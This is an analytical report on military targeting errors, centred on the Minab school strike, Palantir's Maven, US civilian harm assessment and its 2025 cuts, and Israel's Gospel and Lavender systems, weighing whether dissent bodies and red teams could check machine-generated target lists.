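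The targeting systems carried warnings that some of the Iranian records were out of date and needed review. Three people told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). This implies, but does not quite establish, that the school's own record carried a warning. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report and repeated that the United States does not target civilians.

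Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that commanders were short of time because the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A general warning about old data is hard to act on at that scale. If, hypothetically, 400 of 1,000 records had carried one, dropping all 400 would have wrecked the opening attack, and the warnings did not indicate which few might be schools. Commanders could still have asked for recent images of the flagged buildings that stood among houses, which would have been a much shorter list.

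### What part Maven played

Within days of the strike, many critics blamed artificial intelligence. Former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Semafor that the fault lay instead with the thousands of people who compile target lists. They said the compound had probably been on a list that US Central Command maintained over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They were largely describing how such targets normally reach a list, and they spoke in March, before investigators had finished.

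Officials involved in the investigation later told Bloomberg that the site, with its old label, went into Palantir's Maven Smart System along with other candidates and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that senior officials had also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

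Both accounts can be true. People recorded the building as military and failed to correct the record, and software may then have ranked it highly because a Revolutionary Guard naval base was a natural first target. In that case the school was a machine-nominated target, but the mistake was in the data Maven received. A challenger who examined only Maven's ranking would have found it sensible. It remains unclear whether the software scored the site or staff chose it from a list the software had sorted. The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision, which fits either version.

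Accounts also differ on whether Maven should have caught the old data. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, though it is not clear why they did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They said users often expect such software to do more than the contract promises. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven for rechecking intelligence, which suggests that the earlier version did not fully do this.

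If these accounts are right, some staff were reassured because they saw no warning in Maven, while their seniors were setting aside real warnings in the databases. It is not publicly known whether those warnings also appeared in Maven. If they did, it was reasonable for staff to expect Maven to show them, and the failure was in ignoring them. If they did not, people who worked mainly in Maven may never have seen that the record was old.

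### Whether anyone vetted the target

Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Bloomberg also reported that Central Command did vet targets before the war, but CNN's sources described most fixed sites as unverified. These accounts could both be true if the intelligence agencies voted on files without getting new images, or vetted only part of the list. No public account gives their votes on the Minab site.

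A vote might have added little anyway. According to Kaine's letter, the outdated information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is also one of the four voting agencies. If its analysts had checked the file against their own database, they would have found the same outdated information. The agency did not directly address Bloomberg's question about the mislabelled school, but said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources and work closely with the commands.

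Reviewers would also normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, Semafor's sources said. Anyone who noticed an anomaly could have asked for software to compare images of the site pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the target.

### The unpublished investigation

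By early March a preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was probably responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that officials did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the old information. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since.

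According to Cohen's sources, leaders also held off on a standard review in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the intelligence on a strike. One source said the review could have run alongside the investigation. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review, because the case needed someone with no part in the strike. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. Both are fair reasons for care, but neither explains why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, while other officers were still choosing targets in Iran from the same databases.

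In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights.

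A Senate defence bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he submits the Pentagon's report, WOKV reported. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and the report is not known to have been released since. Officials involved in the investigation say it found a series of preventable failures, none of them decisive on its own. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible.

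### Where a challenge could have changed the outcome

The doubt about Minab concerned a fact that could be checked, whether the building was a school. Israel's devil's advocate in 2023 was disputing what Hamas intended, which nobody could look up. Military experts told Semafor that a site identified as a school would have been taken off the target list. An objection to the Minab strike therefore only had to be clear and reach someone with authority over the list.

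The best opportunity came in 2019, when an analyst doubted the target without being asked to, so a devil's advocate would have added little. But the analyst's tool was not linked to the targeting database. If it had been, everyone who reviewed the building over the following years would have seen the analyst's remark. Some might still have passed over it if it mentioned only new walls, just as commanders later set aside warnings about dates. A rule that a target cannot pass review until every remark about it has been answered would have addressed that weakness. In July Kaine asked Hegseth what procedures exist for raising such concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards.

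An assigned devil's advocate would have been more useful shortly before the war, when a few people decided to update mobile targets first and then to proceed despite the warnings on the rest. The advocate could have asked what might have changed at a fixed site in ten years. One possible answer is new occupants, which could have been checked quickly, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Repeating that the records were old would have achieved nothing, because the commanders reportedly knew. An advocate with time to read 50 of 1,000 files, chosen at random, would have had only a 5 percent chance of opening the one for the school.

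A vetting vote could have worked if the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had examined a recent image. An Associated Press analysis found that features visible from the air could have identified the school as civilian. The agency's objection would not have bound the commander, but few objections would have carried more weight. But re-examining hundreds of fixed sites would have required the same analysts who had already run out of time to update the records. A vote a year earlier would have had a much better chance of working than one in the last week of February.

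Even on the last day, leaving the school out would have had little effect on the operation. NPR (2026) reported that the strike on the school was part of a larger strike on a compound, so the other buildings could still have been hit as planned. An officer with the right to suspend a strike on a fixed building for 24 hours could have held this one back while somebody checked. But that right would not have helped the analyst in 2019, when there was no strike to suspend. The objection had to stay attached to the building's record until someone planned a strike.

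## What can civilian harm assessment correct after a strike?

A civilian harm assessment is a military's own inquiry into whether one of its operations killed or injured civilians. It can reveal a faulty target record, rule or piece of software before the same fault leads to another strike. American commands used to carry out these assessments inconsistently. ProPublica reports that the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and a New York Times series on deaths from air strikes pushed the Pentagon to adopt a common procedure.

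### What the Pentagon set out to build

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) lists 11 objectives, which the Pentagon aimed to meet by the end of September 2025. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that binds the whole department, turned much of the plan into standing policy. Together they called for:

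- **Assessment cells** at the combatant commands, which would collect reports of harm and establish what had happened.
- **A common database** of strikes, reports of harm and findings, which the department had never had.
- **The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence**, an office with an initial staff of 30, which would train assessors, study patterns across many strikes and pass on lessons.
- **Civilian Environment Teams**, made up of people such as intelligence analysts, civil engineers and urban planners, who would tell targeting staff where civilians were and which services they depended on.
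- **Measures against misidentification**, including training on confirmation bias, written standards for positively identifying a target, and red teams.

The red teams were to work before strikes, much as the Air Force's inspector general had proposed after the Kabul strike. Each combatant command had to write procedures for using them to counter bias throughout targeting. Under the plan, eight commands were each to start with two red team staff. Later, every command and each subordinate headquarters responsible for strikes was to have four. The Army, which had closed its red teaming school at Fort Leavenworth in 2021, started teaching the subject again in August 2023.

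The plan also included a draft definition of a red team for joint doctrine. Members would have special training, could act as a "devil's advocate", and would consider a plan from the perspective of the civilian environment as well as the enemy's. The definition in the doctrine, which the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) quotes, is much weaker. It describes "an ad hoc organizational element" that examines plans from the perspective of "adversaries and others". A commander could meet this definition with a few untrained officers who think only about the enemy.

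### One report, from arrival to finding

Suppose an aid group emails a US command to say that an air strike on Tuesday night killed a family of five in a workshop that repaired water pumps. The command's staff had listed the building as a rocket store. Under the 2023 instruction, the case would go through these steps:

1. **Intake.** The assessment cell needs the date, time and place, whether anyone was hurt, and some indication that US forces may have been responsible. If the email leaves something out, the cell asks the aid group.
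2. **Initial review.** The cell, or another unit that had no direct part in the strike, compares the email with other reports and with records of US operations, allowing for errors in the reported time and place. If no operation fits, the reviewers can recommend closing the case.
3. **Assessment.** Assessors consider all reasonably available information, including witness accounts and social media. They decide whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians, estimate how many it killed and injured, and explain how it happened.
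4. **Approval.** The commander, or someone the commander appoints, approves the report, sends it back or gives the case to another unit.
5. **Follow-up.** The command normally publishes its results at least every quarter and sends its data and lessons to the Center. It must reopen the case if new information could change the result.

The standard in the third step is fairly generous to the aid group. If there is reason to believe the strike killed civilians, and no stronger reason to believe it did not, the assessors must find that it did, even without imagery. A finding of harm does not imply that anyone broke the law, which should make it easier for a commander to accept.

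The main weakness is that the assessors work for the command that carried out the strike, and its commander approves their report. They depend on the commander much as a staff red team does.

### Where the finding could go

If the assessors conclude that the building was a pump workshop, they have found an error that could also affect other targets. Correcting the workshop's record matters little once the building is gone. It is more important to find other buildings that were listed for the same reason, such as a tip from the same informant or an analyst mistaking pump casings for rocket tubes.

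Several of the plan's actions bear on target records. Commands had to enter their damage assessments into the official target database. An intelligence office had to add information about civilian life to MIDB, and to its successor. MIDB was the database that still listed the Minab school as a naval facility. Joint doctrine was to treat harm assessments as a source for updating the picture of the civilian population. But none of these actions required anyone to correct an entry from "rocket store" to "workshop", or to recheck other entries that relied on the same source.

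Assessments were more clearly connected to rules, because commands had to act on the lessons they learned. A command might decide, for instance, that pipes seen from the air are not enough to identify a rocket store. Wes Bryant, who was the Center's chief of harm assessments, told ProPublica that when Admiral Frank Bradley ran Joint Special Operations Command, he ordered reviews of errant strikes and used the findings to require changes. The command also developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General.

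**Training labels.** Software that learned from images of the workshop labelled "rocket store" will keep rating similar workshops highly until someone corrects the label and retrains the software. The instruction's assessment procedure has no step for sending a finding to the people who train such software. The minimum data that commands must keep on each case include the date, the place, the munition and a description of the target, but not whether software nominated the target or what score it gave. Even a complete database would therefore not have shown whether machine-nominated targets were wrong more often than others, unless a command had added those details.

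The database never came into use. The Army had finished three of five planned test versions and expected the first users in October 2025, but it stopped paying for the project that year. No public evidence shows that a harm finding ever corrected a target record or a training label. The best example of a finding changing a rule comes from Bradley's command, and that change depended on one commander's interest.

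### How often the military accepts a report

For a 2021 series, the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the U.S. military's assessments of reported civilian harm, mostly from the air war against Islamic State. The military had accepted only a small minority of the reports. Assessors often dismissed a report because video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was frequently too short to show whether anyone had died.

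RAND researchers who studied the battle for Raqqa, Syria, found that military leaders "too often waved off reports of civilian casualties", according to ProPublica. Bryant said every command's first reaction was to deny that it had killed civilians.

In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions used against Iran. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, has logged hundreds of incidents there, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). These figures don't show the share of reports that the command accepted, because several munitions may hit one target, Israel was also bombing Iran, and a command can assess a report without opening a formal investigation. But one investigation is very few for a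 campaign of that size. Cooper also said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, although the 2023 procedure exists largely to do that.

Outside groups sometimes cannot submit a report directly to a military command. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send Southern Command its evidence of civilian casualties and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center instead.

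Some rejections are certainly correct. Witnesses can be mistaken about whose aircraft they heard, and an armed group can invent casualties or describe its dead fighters as civilians. The instruction directs assessors to consider disinformation, so a low acceptance rate does not by itself prove that they are careless.

A more serious problem is the evidence assessors use. The instruction bars people who took part in a strike from assessing it, but does not bar assessors from relying on the intelligence behind it. In the workshop case, an uninvolved officer might open the target file, read that the building was a rocket store, and conclude that the dead were probably fighters. The command could then reject a report of civilian deaths on the grounds that the dead "were not civilians", an explanation the instruction allows. The command would have relied on the same mistake twice, as the planners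 in Belgrade did.

Such findings would also make software look more accurate than it is. In the earlier invented example, software nominated 600 people, of whom 150 were civilians. Suppose the force strikes all 600, outsiders report 60 of the wrongful strikes, and assessors accept 15 of those reports. The military would then record 585 of the 600 nominations as correct, or 97.5 percent, when the true figure is 75 percent. If developers retrained the software on those records, the training data would include 135 civilians labeled as fighters.

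Commands could reduce this risk by having one assessor write down what the outside evidence shows before seeing the target file, just as a strike cell brings in a fresh analyst. Any disagreement with the file would then be on record.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing or greatly reducing the Center. The Army also proposed scrapping the action plan and the 2023 instruction. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but offices across the department had long since stopped work in anticipation. The steering committee for the plan had not met since December 2024, and the Army had stopped funding red team instructors and the database.

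The published staffing figures come from different sources and cover different groups:

| Group | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | 40 in January 2025 | 9 at the end of 2025 | The Center's annual report, obtained by The Intercept |
| The Center | Roughly 30 | Exists "mostly on paper" | ProPublica, citing former staff |
| Everyone assigned to civilian harm work | About 200 | About 90 percent of the work gone | ProPublica, citing former staff |
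| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, before some rehiring for the Iran war | ProPublica |

The two starting figures for the Center may differ because the higher one includes contractors. The nine people who remained were seven civilians and two members of the military. NPR reported in March 2026 that commands were paying from their own budgets for analysts to do work the Pentagon had once organised centrally, so some capacity survived outside these counts.

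The programme had problems before the cuts. The Department of Defense Inspector General blamed slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions. In February 2025 the evaluators rated most of the 11 objectives mostly complete. By July they considered all 11 at risk, and at the end of September none was complete. Bryant, who was forced out in the cuts, told The Intercept that the evaluators' report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

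While it was shrinking, the Center built a prototype AI assistant by loading data about civilians into AskSage, a platform the Army already used. In an Army training exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 percent, which would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. Several units have asked for it. The Center also used Maven to build a tool that gives commands a fuller picture of civilian life, and one defence official said it offered a "better layer of protection".

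These tools mainly describe the civilian environment during operations and do not investigate deaths after a strike. They might have helped at Minab if their data showed the school, since the analysts there ran out of time to check fixed buildings. But the 97 percent figure measures speed, and a fast assessment based on an old record would still describe the site as a naval facility. The Pentagon would need to compare the assistant's assessments with what is on the ground, and a record of past mistakes would be a good place to start.

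### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon says it is obeying the law. Its policy chief told the evaluators that the department had appointed the senior official Congress required, and that the Center was still operating with full-time staff. He rejected their recommendation to write a plan for complying with the law. He argued that the Center and the department's policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and officials were reviewing both. The Joint Staff added that it already shares lessons from past incidents and cannot do so faster without lowering their quality.

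The evaluators held that the law requires more than appointing an official. The official must also oversee a working policy, with common standards for recording and investigating harm, and the Center has specific duties. Three of the Center's nine purposes were meant to rely on the database that the Army stopped funding.

Critics of the programme also argue more broadly, according to ProPublica, that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. Hegseth has made "lethality" his priority and complained that "stupid rules of engagement" get in the way of winning.

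Normal target vetting and validation, which require staff to check what they are attacking, did not prevent the strikes in Kabul and Minab. Another layer of review can slow staff down, but an assessment done after a strike cannot delay that strike. A commander who expects an assessment may still hesitate the next time. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands, who have no obvious interest in slowing their own operations, warned that cutting the programme would waste munitions on the wrong targets and increase the risk to US troops.

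The programme's supporters cannot show how many lives it would have saved. Current and former staff told ProPublica it is impossible to know whether a larger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen or Iran. One defence official told The Intercept Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

### Early Maven strikes in Syria and Somalia

In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Nearby, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars, draws partly on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who revealed Maven's role in 2026.

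The military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the mistake was treating it as hostile, so correcting a training label would have changed nothing. An assessment could have corrected the rule for attacking vehicles near a raid, but only if the military accepted that it had hit civilians.

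Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's algorithms at Baledogle air base in December 2017. These computer vision programs detected people and vehicles in video, and their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it.

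The claim that there is no evidence of a reduction in civilian deaths is much easier to support than the claim that the software caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes the algorithms assisted, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without Maven. President Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and US forces then carried out many more strikes there. If, hypothetically, 10 strikes had killed 10 civilians before the change and 40 strikes had killed 20 afterwards, total deaths would have doubled while deaths per strike halved.

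Somalia was also an unusual place to introduce the software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the war there was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. Loose procedures might have led to more mistakes with or without AI. The early software was much simpler than today's Maven Smart System, so a result from Somalia is weak evidence of how the current system performs.

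The study still seriously challenges the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer. The Pentagon could test that claim by recording which strikes used Maven and comparing their rate of civilian harm with that of similar strikes that did not. Its assessors would also need to accept well-founded reports from outside, because otherwise they would count many of the civilians killed in both groups of strikes as fighters.

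## Could a dissent body keep up with a machine-generated target list?

A civilian harm assessor can spend weeks on one strike. Someone who challenges a target has to do it between the nomination and the strike, while also reviewing other targets from lists that software has made much longer.

### Reported volumes and review times

In December 2022 Aviv Kochavi, then Israel's chief of staff, said that the army's target division had identified "as many targets in a month as it did in a year". The war in Gaza raised the pace again. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite the military's own count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December. The military said it used AI to select many of them and credited Gospel, the system that recommends buildings. The military did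 not say how many targets people had found without it.

Accounts of how carefully staff checked Gospel's recommendations conflict. A source told +972 Magazine that staff worked from a checklist and were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The military says that intelligence researchers study each recommendation before operational and legal teams examine it. Yeni Şafak's *Israel's AI system used in Gaza attacks has decades of history* cites a Washington Post finding that soldiers cut the time for evaluating a target to as little as three minutes. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the same investigation, says an analyst vets the recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank. Both descriptions could be accurate, since two people can approve a target within three minutes.

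Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reports that the Lavender program, which rated people, marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One of his sources spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that speed, 26 people could review all 37,000 in one eight-hour shift.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. It says that Lavender is a database, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that IDF procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every target. Fortune (2024) repeated the officers' claims but could not verify them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy.

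The volume alone does not prove that the checks were cursory. If each of the 15,000 targets had taken an analyst four hours, about 215 people working eight hours every day could have reviewed them all in those 35 days, and a large intelligence service could have found that many. Logs showing how long each file stayed open would do a lot to settle the dispute, but the IDF is not known to have published any.

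The reported number of targets found with Maven has also grown. Central Command's chief technology officer said the command used Maven to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people double-checked the recommendations. Two years later, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that Palantir built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day.

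Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and that before the Iran campaign Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Those times are for compiling the list, and no public account gives the time a person spent checking each target. Cuts at the Pentagon had left its civilian harm teams with fewer than 20 people. If they had all spent an eight-hour shift checking 1,000 targets, each target would have got less than ten minutes of one person's time.

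### How many people a review would need

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day, 100 of them wrong, and a proper review takes one analyst four hours. That is enough time to read the raw intelligence, find a recent image and look for an innocent explanation. Reviewing every target would take 4,000 hours of work a day, or 500 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Covering all seven days would take 700 analysts, each working five days a week.

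A smaller team has to choose which targets to review. It could pick them at random or triage them, starting with the nominations that look most likely to be wrong.

| What the team reviews | Targets a day | People on shift | Wrongful nominations among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| A random 5% | 50 | 25 | About 5 |
| 50 targets chosen by triage, 40% of them wrong | 50 | 25 | 20 |

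Triage finds four times as many mistakes with the same 25 people. But even if the reviewers recognise all 20 mistakes, another 80 remain among the 980 targets that go forward, so the share of wrongful nominations falls only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. A random sample finds fewer mistakes but gives a better estimate of how many the whole list contains.

Five hundred reviewers would be a lot, but the software also saves labour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. An army could staff the full review by moving 700 of the 1,980 people it saved, a little over a third, into checking. The comparison is rough, because the 2,000 were not reviewing 1,000 targets a day, but it suggests that cursory review is partly a choice about how to use the freed staff. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) similarly argues that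 Gospel and Lavender could have been a useful starting point in Gaza if the IDF had employed enough analysts to study each recommendation.

Reviewers also only have to keep up with the strikes, not with the software, and the pace of strikes depends on how many bombs and pilots are available. An Israeli colonel said in October 2023 that AI had for the first time let the army assemble new targets faster than it attacked them. When that happens, approved targets wait for aircraft, and reviewers can examine them in the meantime.

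### Challenging only high-stakes targets

The simplest way to reduce the work is to challenge only the targets where a mistake would matter most. In 1975 General Wilson proposed a devil's advocate for intelligence papers that were unusually significant, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. For targets, similar triggers might be:

- the strike could kill more than a set number of civilians;
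- an analyst, an agency or a database disagrees with the file;
- a mistake could widen the war or damage relations with another country.

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer who works on AI for special operations forces, takes a similar position in *The Triage Trap*. He wants "friction", meaning deliberate slowness, for planned or strategic strikes, where the consequences for escalation and legality are greatest. He would relax it for missile defence and drone swarms, where survival depends on reacting within seconds.

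If the triggers select 100 of the 1,000 targets, 50 people can review them all. Commanders would probably accept this design more easily than any other, because it leaves most of their list alone and focuses review on the targets where they also have the most to lose.

Triggers can fail because they depend on what the file contains. In Belgrade the file described a Yugoslav military supply office, and in Minab it described a naval facility. Neither file mentioned an embassy or a school, so a trigger for embassies and schools would have missed both. Some triggers should therefore use facts that a wrong label does not affect, such as the age of the newest image or the number of homes within 100 metres.

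A second problem is that strikes on routine targets can do more harm in total than strikes on prominent ones. Fortune reported that the officers who described Lavender said they spent only seconds on most names, partly because the people were of such low importance. Under these triggers, many such names would get no review. If 10 percent of the 900 routine nominations in the example are wrong, and each of those strikes kills a family of four, 360 civilians would die in a day without anyone having challenged any of the files.

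### Challenging the rule behind a class of targets

A few decisions often produce thousands of routine nominations. By Abraham's account, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had chosen someone. A devil's advocate would have done far more good by challenging that decision than by disputing a few dozen of the 37,000 names. Fortune also reported that Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Someone who read that data before the program rated anyone could have asked why they were included.

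Examining a rule can take far less time than reviewing every target it nominates. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 daily nominations depend on a rule that treats membership of a militant's messaging group as strong evidence. Five people examining that rule for four days would use 160 hours, the same as 40 individual reviews. If they find that cousins and neighbours often share such groups, and the commander drops the rule, 300 doubtful targets leave the list every day. The team can also examine rules before a campaign starts, when a delay puts nobody in danger.

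But a sound rule can still produce a wrongful nomination when a record is false. Few military lawyers would object to treating Revolutionary Guard naval bases as military objectives, and a team that approved that rule would not have protected the school in Minab. A rule could also be right for 90 percent of people but wrong for most taxi drivers, who phone many strangers and move around at odd hours.

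Software that has learned patterns from data may not contain a written rule for challengers to dispute. They would have to infer from its nominations what counts as evidence, which is a different job from criticising a memo and needs different tests.

### Automated checks for old or conflicting data

Software can compare every target record with other sources and flag discrepancies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, so that people can look into anomalies. Palantir added a similar function to Maven after Minab. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function looks for facts that would disqualify a target and has already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often it raised false alarms.

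Such a check takes almost no work per target, so it can cover the whole list. It can also guide triage. Suppose it flags 60 of the 100 wrongful nominations and 10 percent of the 900 correct ones. Of the 150 flagged targets, 40 percent would be real errors. A team of 25 could review 50 flagged targets and expect to find 20 errors, as in the table, while a team of 75 could review all 150 and find 60.

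Officers may put more trust in the 40 wrongful nominations that the check misses, because those nominations passed it. The check could also raise too many flags. If it wrongly flagged a third of the correct targets, it would produce 360 flags, only one in six of them justified, and commanders would soon learn to ignore them. Before Minab, senior commanders reportedly approved strikes despite warnings about old records. A flag that shows a business listing for a school at the target's address is much harder to dismiss than one that gives only the date of the record.

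The comparison must also use a source that does not share the original mistake. In Belgrade, a second database repeated the error. Public maps would have helped in Minab, but they may be years out of date in a city where half the population has fled, and an enemy who knew about the check could add a false clinic to a map to protect a weapons store. This design is also much better suited to the buildings Gospel nominates than to the people Lavender nominates, because no public listing shows whether a man has left an armed group.

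### A model that argues against each nomination

A language model could write a case against every target, citing innocent reasons for a man's phone calls, a missing image, or an informant who has been wrong before. In the experiments on AI devil's advocates, a program that wrote objections to another program's advice improved group decisions, though mainly on the kinds of cases the advising program had been trained on.

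Such a model can easily write 1,000 objections a day. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, which would occupy a little over ten people on eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than 500, but five minutes is 15 times as long as Abraham's source spent on a name. An officer who spends only 20 seconds on each objection will read just its first lines.

If the model objects to every target, the reader learns nothing from the fact that it objected. The regular warnings of Israel's devil's advocate office have the same defect. The model could instead rank its objections and pass on the strongest 50. This would help if strong objections tend to point to wrongful nominations rather than to files with a lot of text to criticise, but only a test on resolved cases could show whether they do.

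The objector would also probably share blind spots with the software it criticised if both ran on the same model or read the same records. A model given the Minab file might have written fluently about the risk to sailors' families on the base, but it could have found the school only if it could search outside the file.

Talbert describes a related problem, the triage trap, in which software can remove alternatives before an officer sees them. This differs from the case where the officer sees the alternatives but gives the recommendation too much weight. He recalls a training exercise in which he helped play the enemy. The AI monitoring hotel cameras for his side lost a man who left by a side door with his head lowered, so it gave that camera a low priority. A human analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his walk. A model used to challenge only the matches on the screen would not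 have found him. An objector therefore needs the material that the software discarded, including any evidence that a nominated person is a civilian.

The design of the screen matters too. Talbert suggests that analysts record their own judgment before they see the software's confidence score, and that questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. He would also require the person who authorises a strike to state in one sentence why the target qualifies now. These steps take little effort, but he admits that tired staff may do them by rote. An officer who types "confirmed militant, meets criteria" 80 times in one shift is not giving a separate reason for each target.

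### The power to advise, delay or block

The red team that questioned the CIA's case on Abbottabad needed only to advise, because the president had asked for its opinion and had one target to consider. A commander with 1,000 targets a day might receive 50 written objections, 30 of them mistaken, and would likely read the first few and leave the rest to the staff who nominated the targets. For long lists, a dissent body probably also needs some power to put a target on hold until someone has answered its objection.

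Holding strikes would disrupt a campaign less when the target list is long. If the team suspends strikes on 50 fixed buildings for a day, aircraft can attack the next approved targets instead. The team would need a limit on how many targets it could hold, because a cautious team could otherwise stop the campaign by objecting to everything. A limit of 50 would also force the team to decide which objections it believed. Commanders should still be able to override a hold in an emergency, and the overrides should be counted.

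A stronger power makes sense for the software itself. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic proposes red teams with formal authority to block the deployment of a targeting model. These teams would attack the model to find its faults, and would be staffed with data scientists, military planners, electronic warfare specialists and liaison officers from allied forces. He writes that programme managers can now acknowledge a red team's findings and still field the system by calling the risk acceptable. He argues that network security teams already have the authority he proposes.

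Ruzic's main worry is that software will mistake allied forces for the enemy. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed its two crew members. But his proposal would apply equally to models that mistake civilians for fighters. Blocking a model is also easier to justify than blocking a single strike, because one decision affects thousands of nominations, testers can repeat their experiments if the commander disputes them, and no enemy is about to escape before the model is deployed.

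The power would be easy to evade if it applied only once. Officers who used Lavender reportedly changed its threshold, and a model that passed its tests at one threshold may perform badly at a lower one. The team would have to approve each change to the threshold, the training data or the definition of a target. Ruzic adds that commanders in the field need advance authority to switch off a model that behaves erratically, and a rehearsed way of working without it. Rehearsal matters because staff who have handed most of the work to software may no longer be able to do it by hand, which would leave their commander unwilling to switch the model off.

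People make mistakes too, so the team should compare a model with the procedure that would replace it. If tired analysts were wrong 20 percent of the time, blocking a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time would be a poor decision.

### The case against slowing the list

Commanders have good reasons to resist these checks. If a review delays a strike on a rocket crew by four hours, the crew may fire again and kill people, whose deaths matter as much as those from a wrongful strike. Talbert writes that in "peer conflict", meaning war against an equally strong enemy, "slow can be dead". A small unit may also lack the staff to have one person find a target and another authorise the attack.

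Review also gives targets time to escape. Suppose one in ten correct targets escapes while the strike waits for review. In the triage example, the team reviews 30 correct targets and 20 wrongful ones, so it loses three correct targets and can prevent 20 wrongful strikes. With random selection, it reviews 45 correct targets and five wrongful ones, so it loses four or five correct targets and can prevent five wrongful strikes. Many commanders would accept the first trade and reject the second. A force that wants random reviews to measure its error rate should therefore run them without delaying strikes, or use targets that cannot move.

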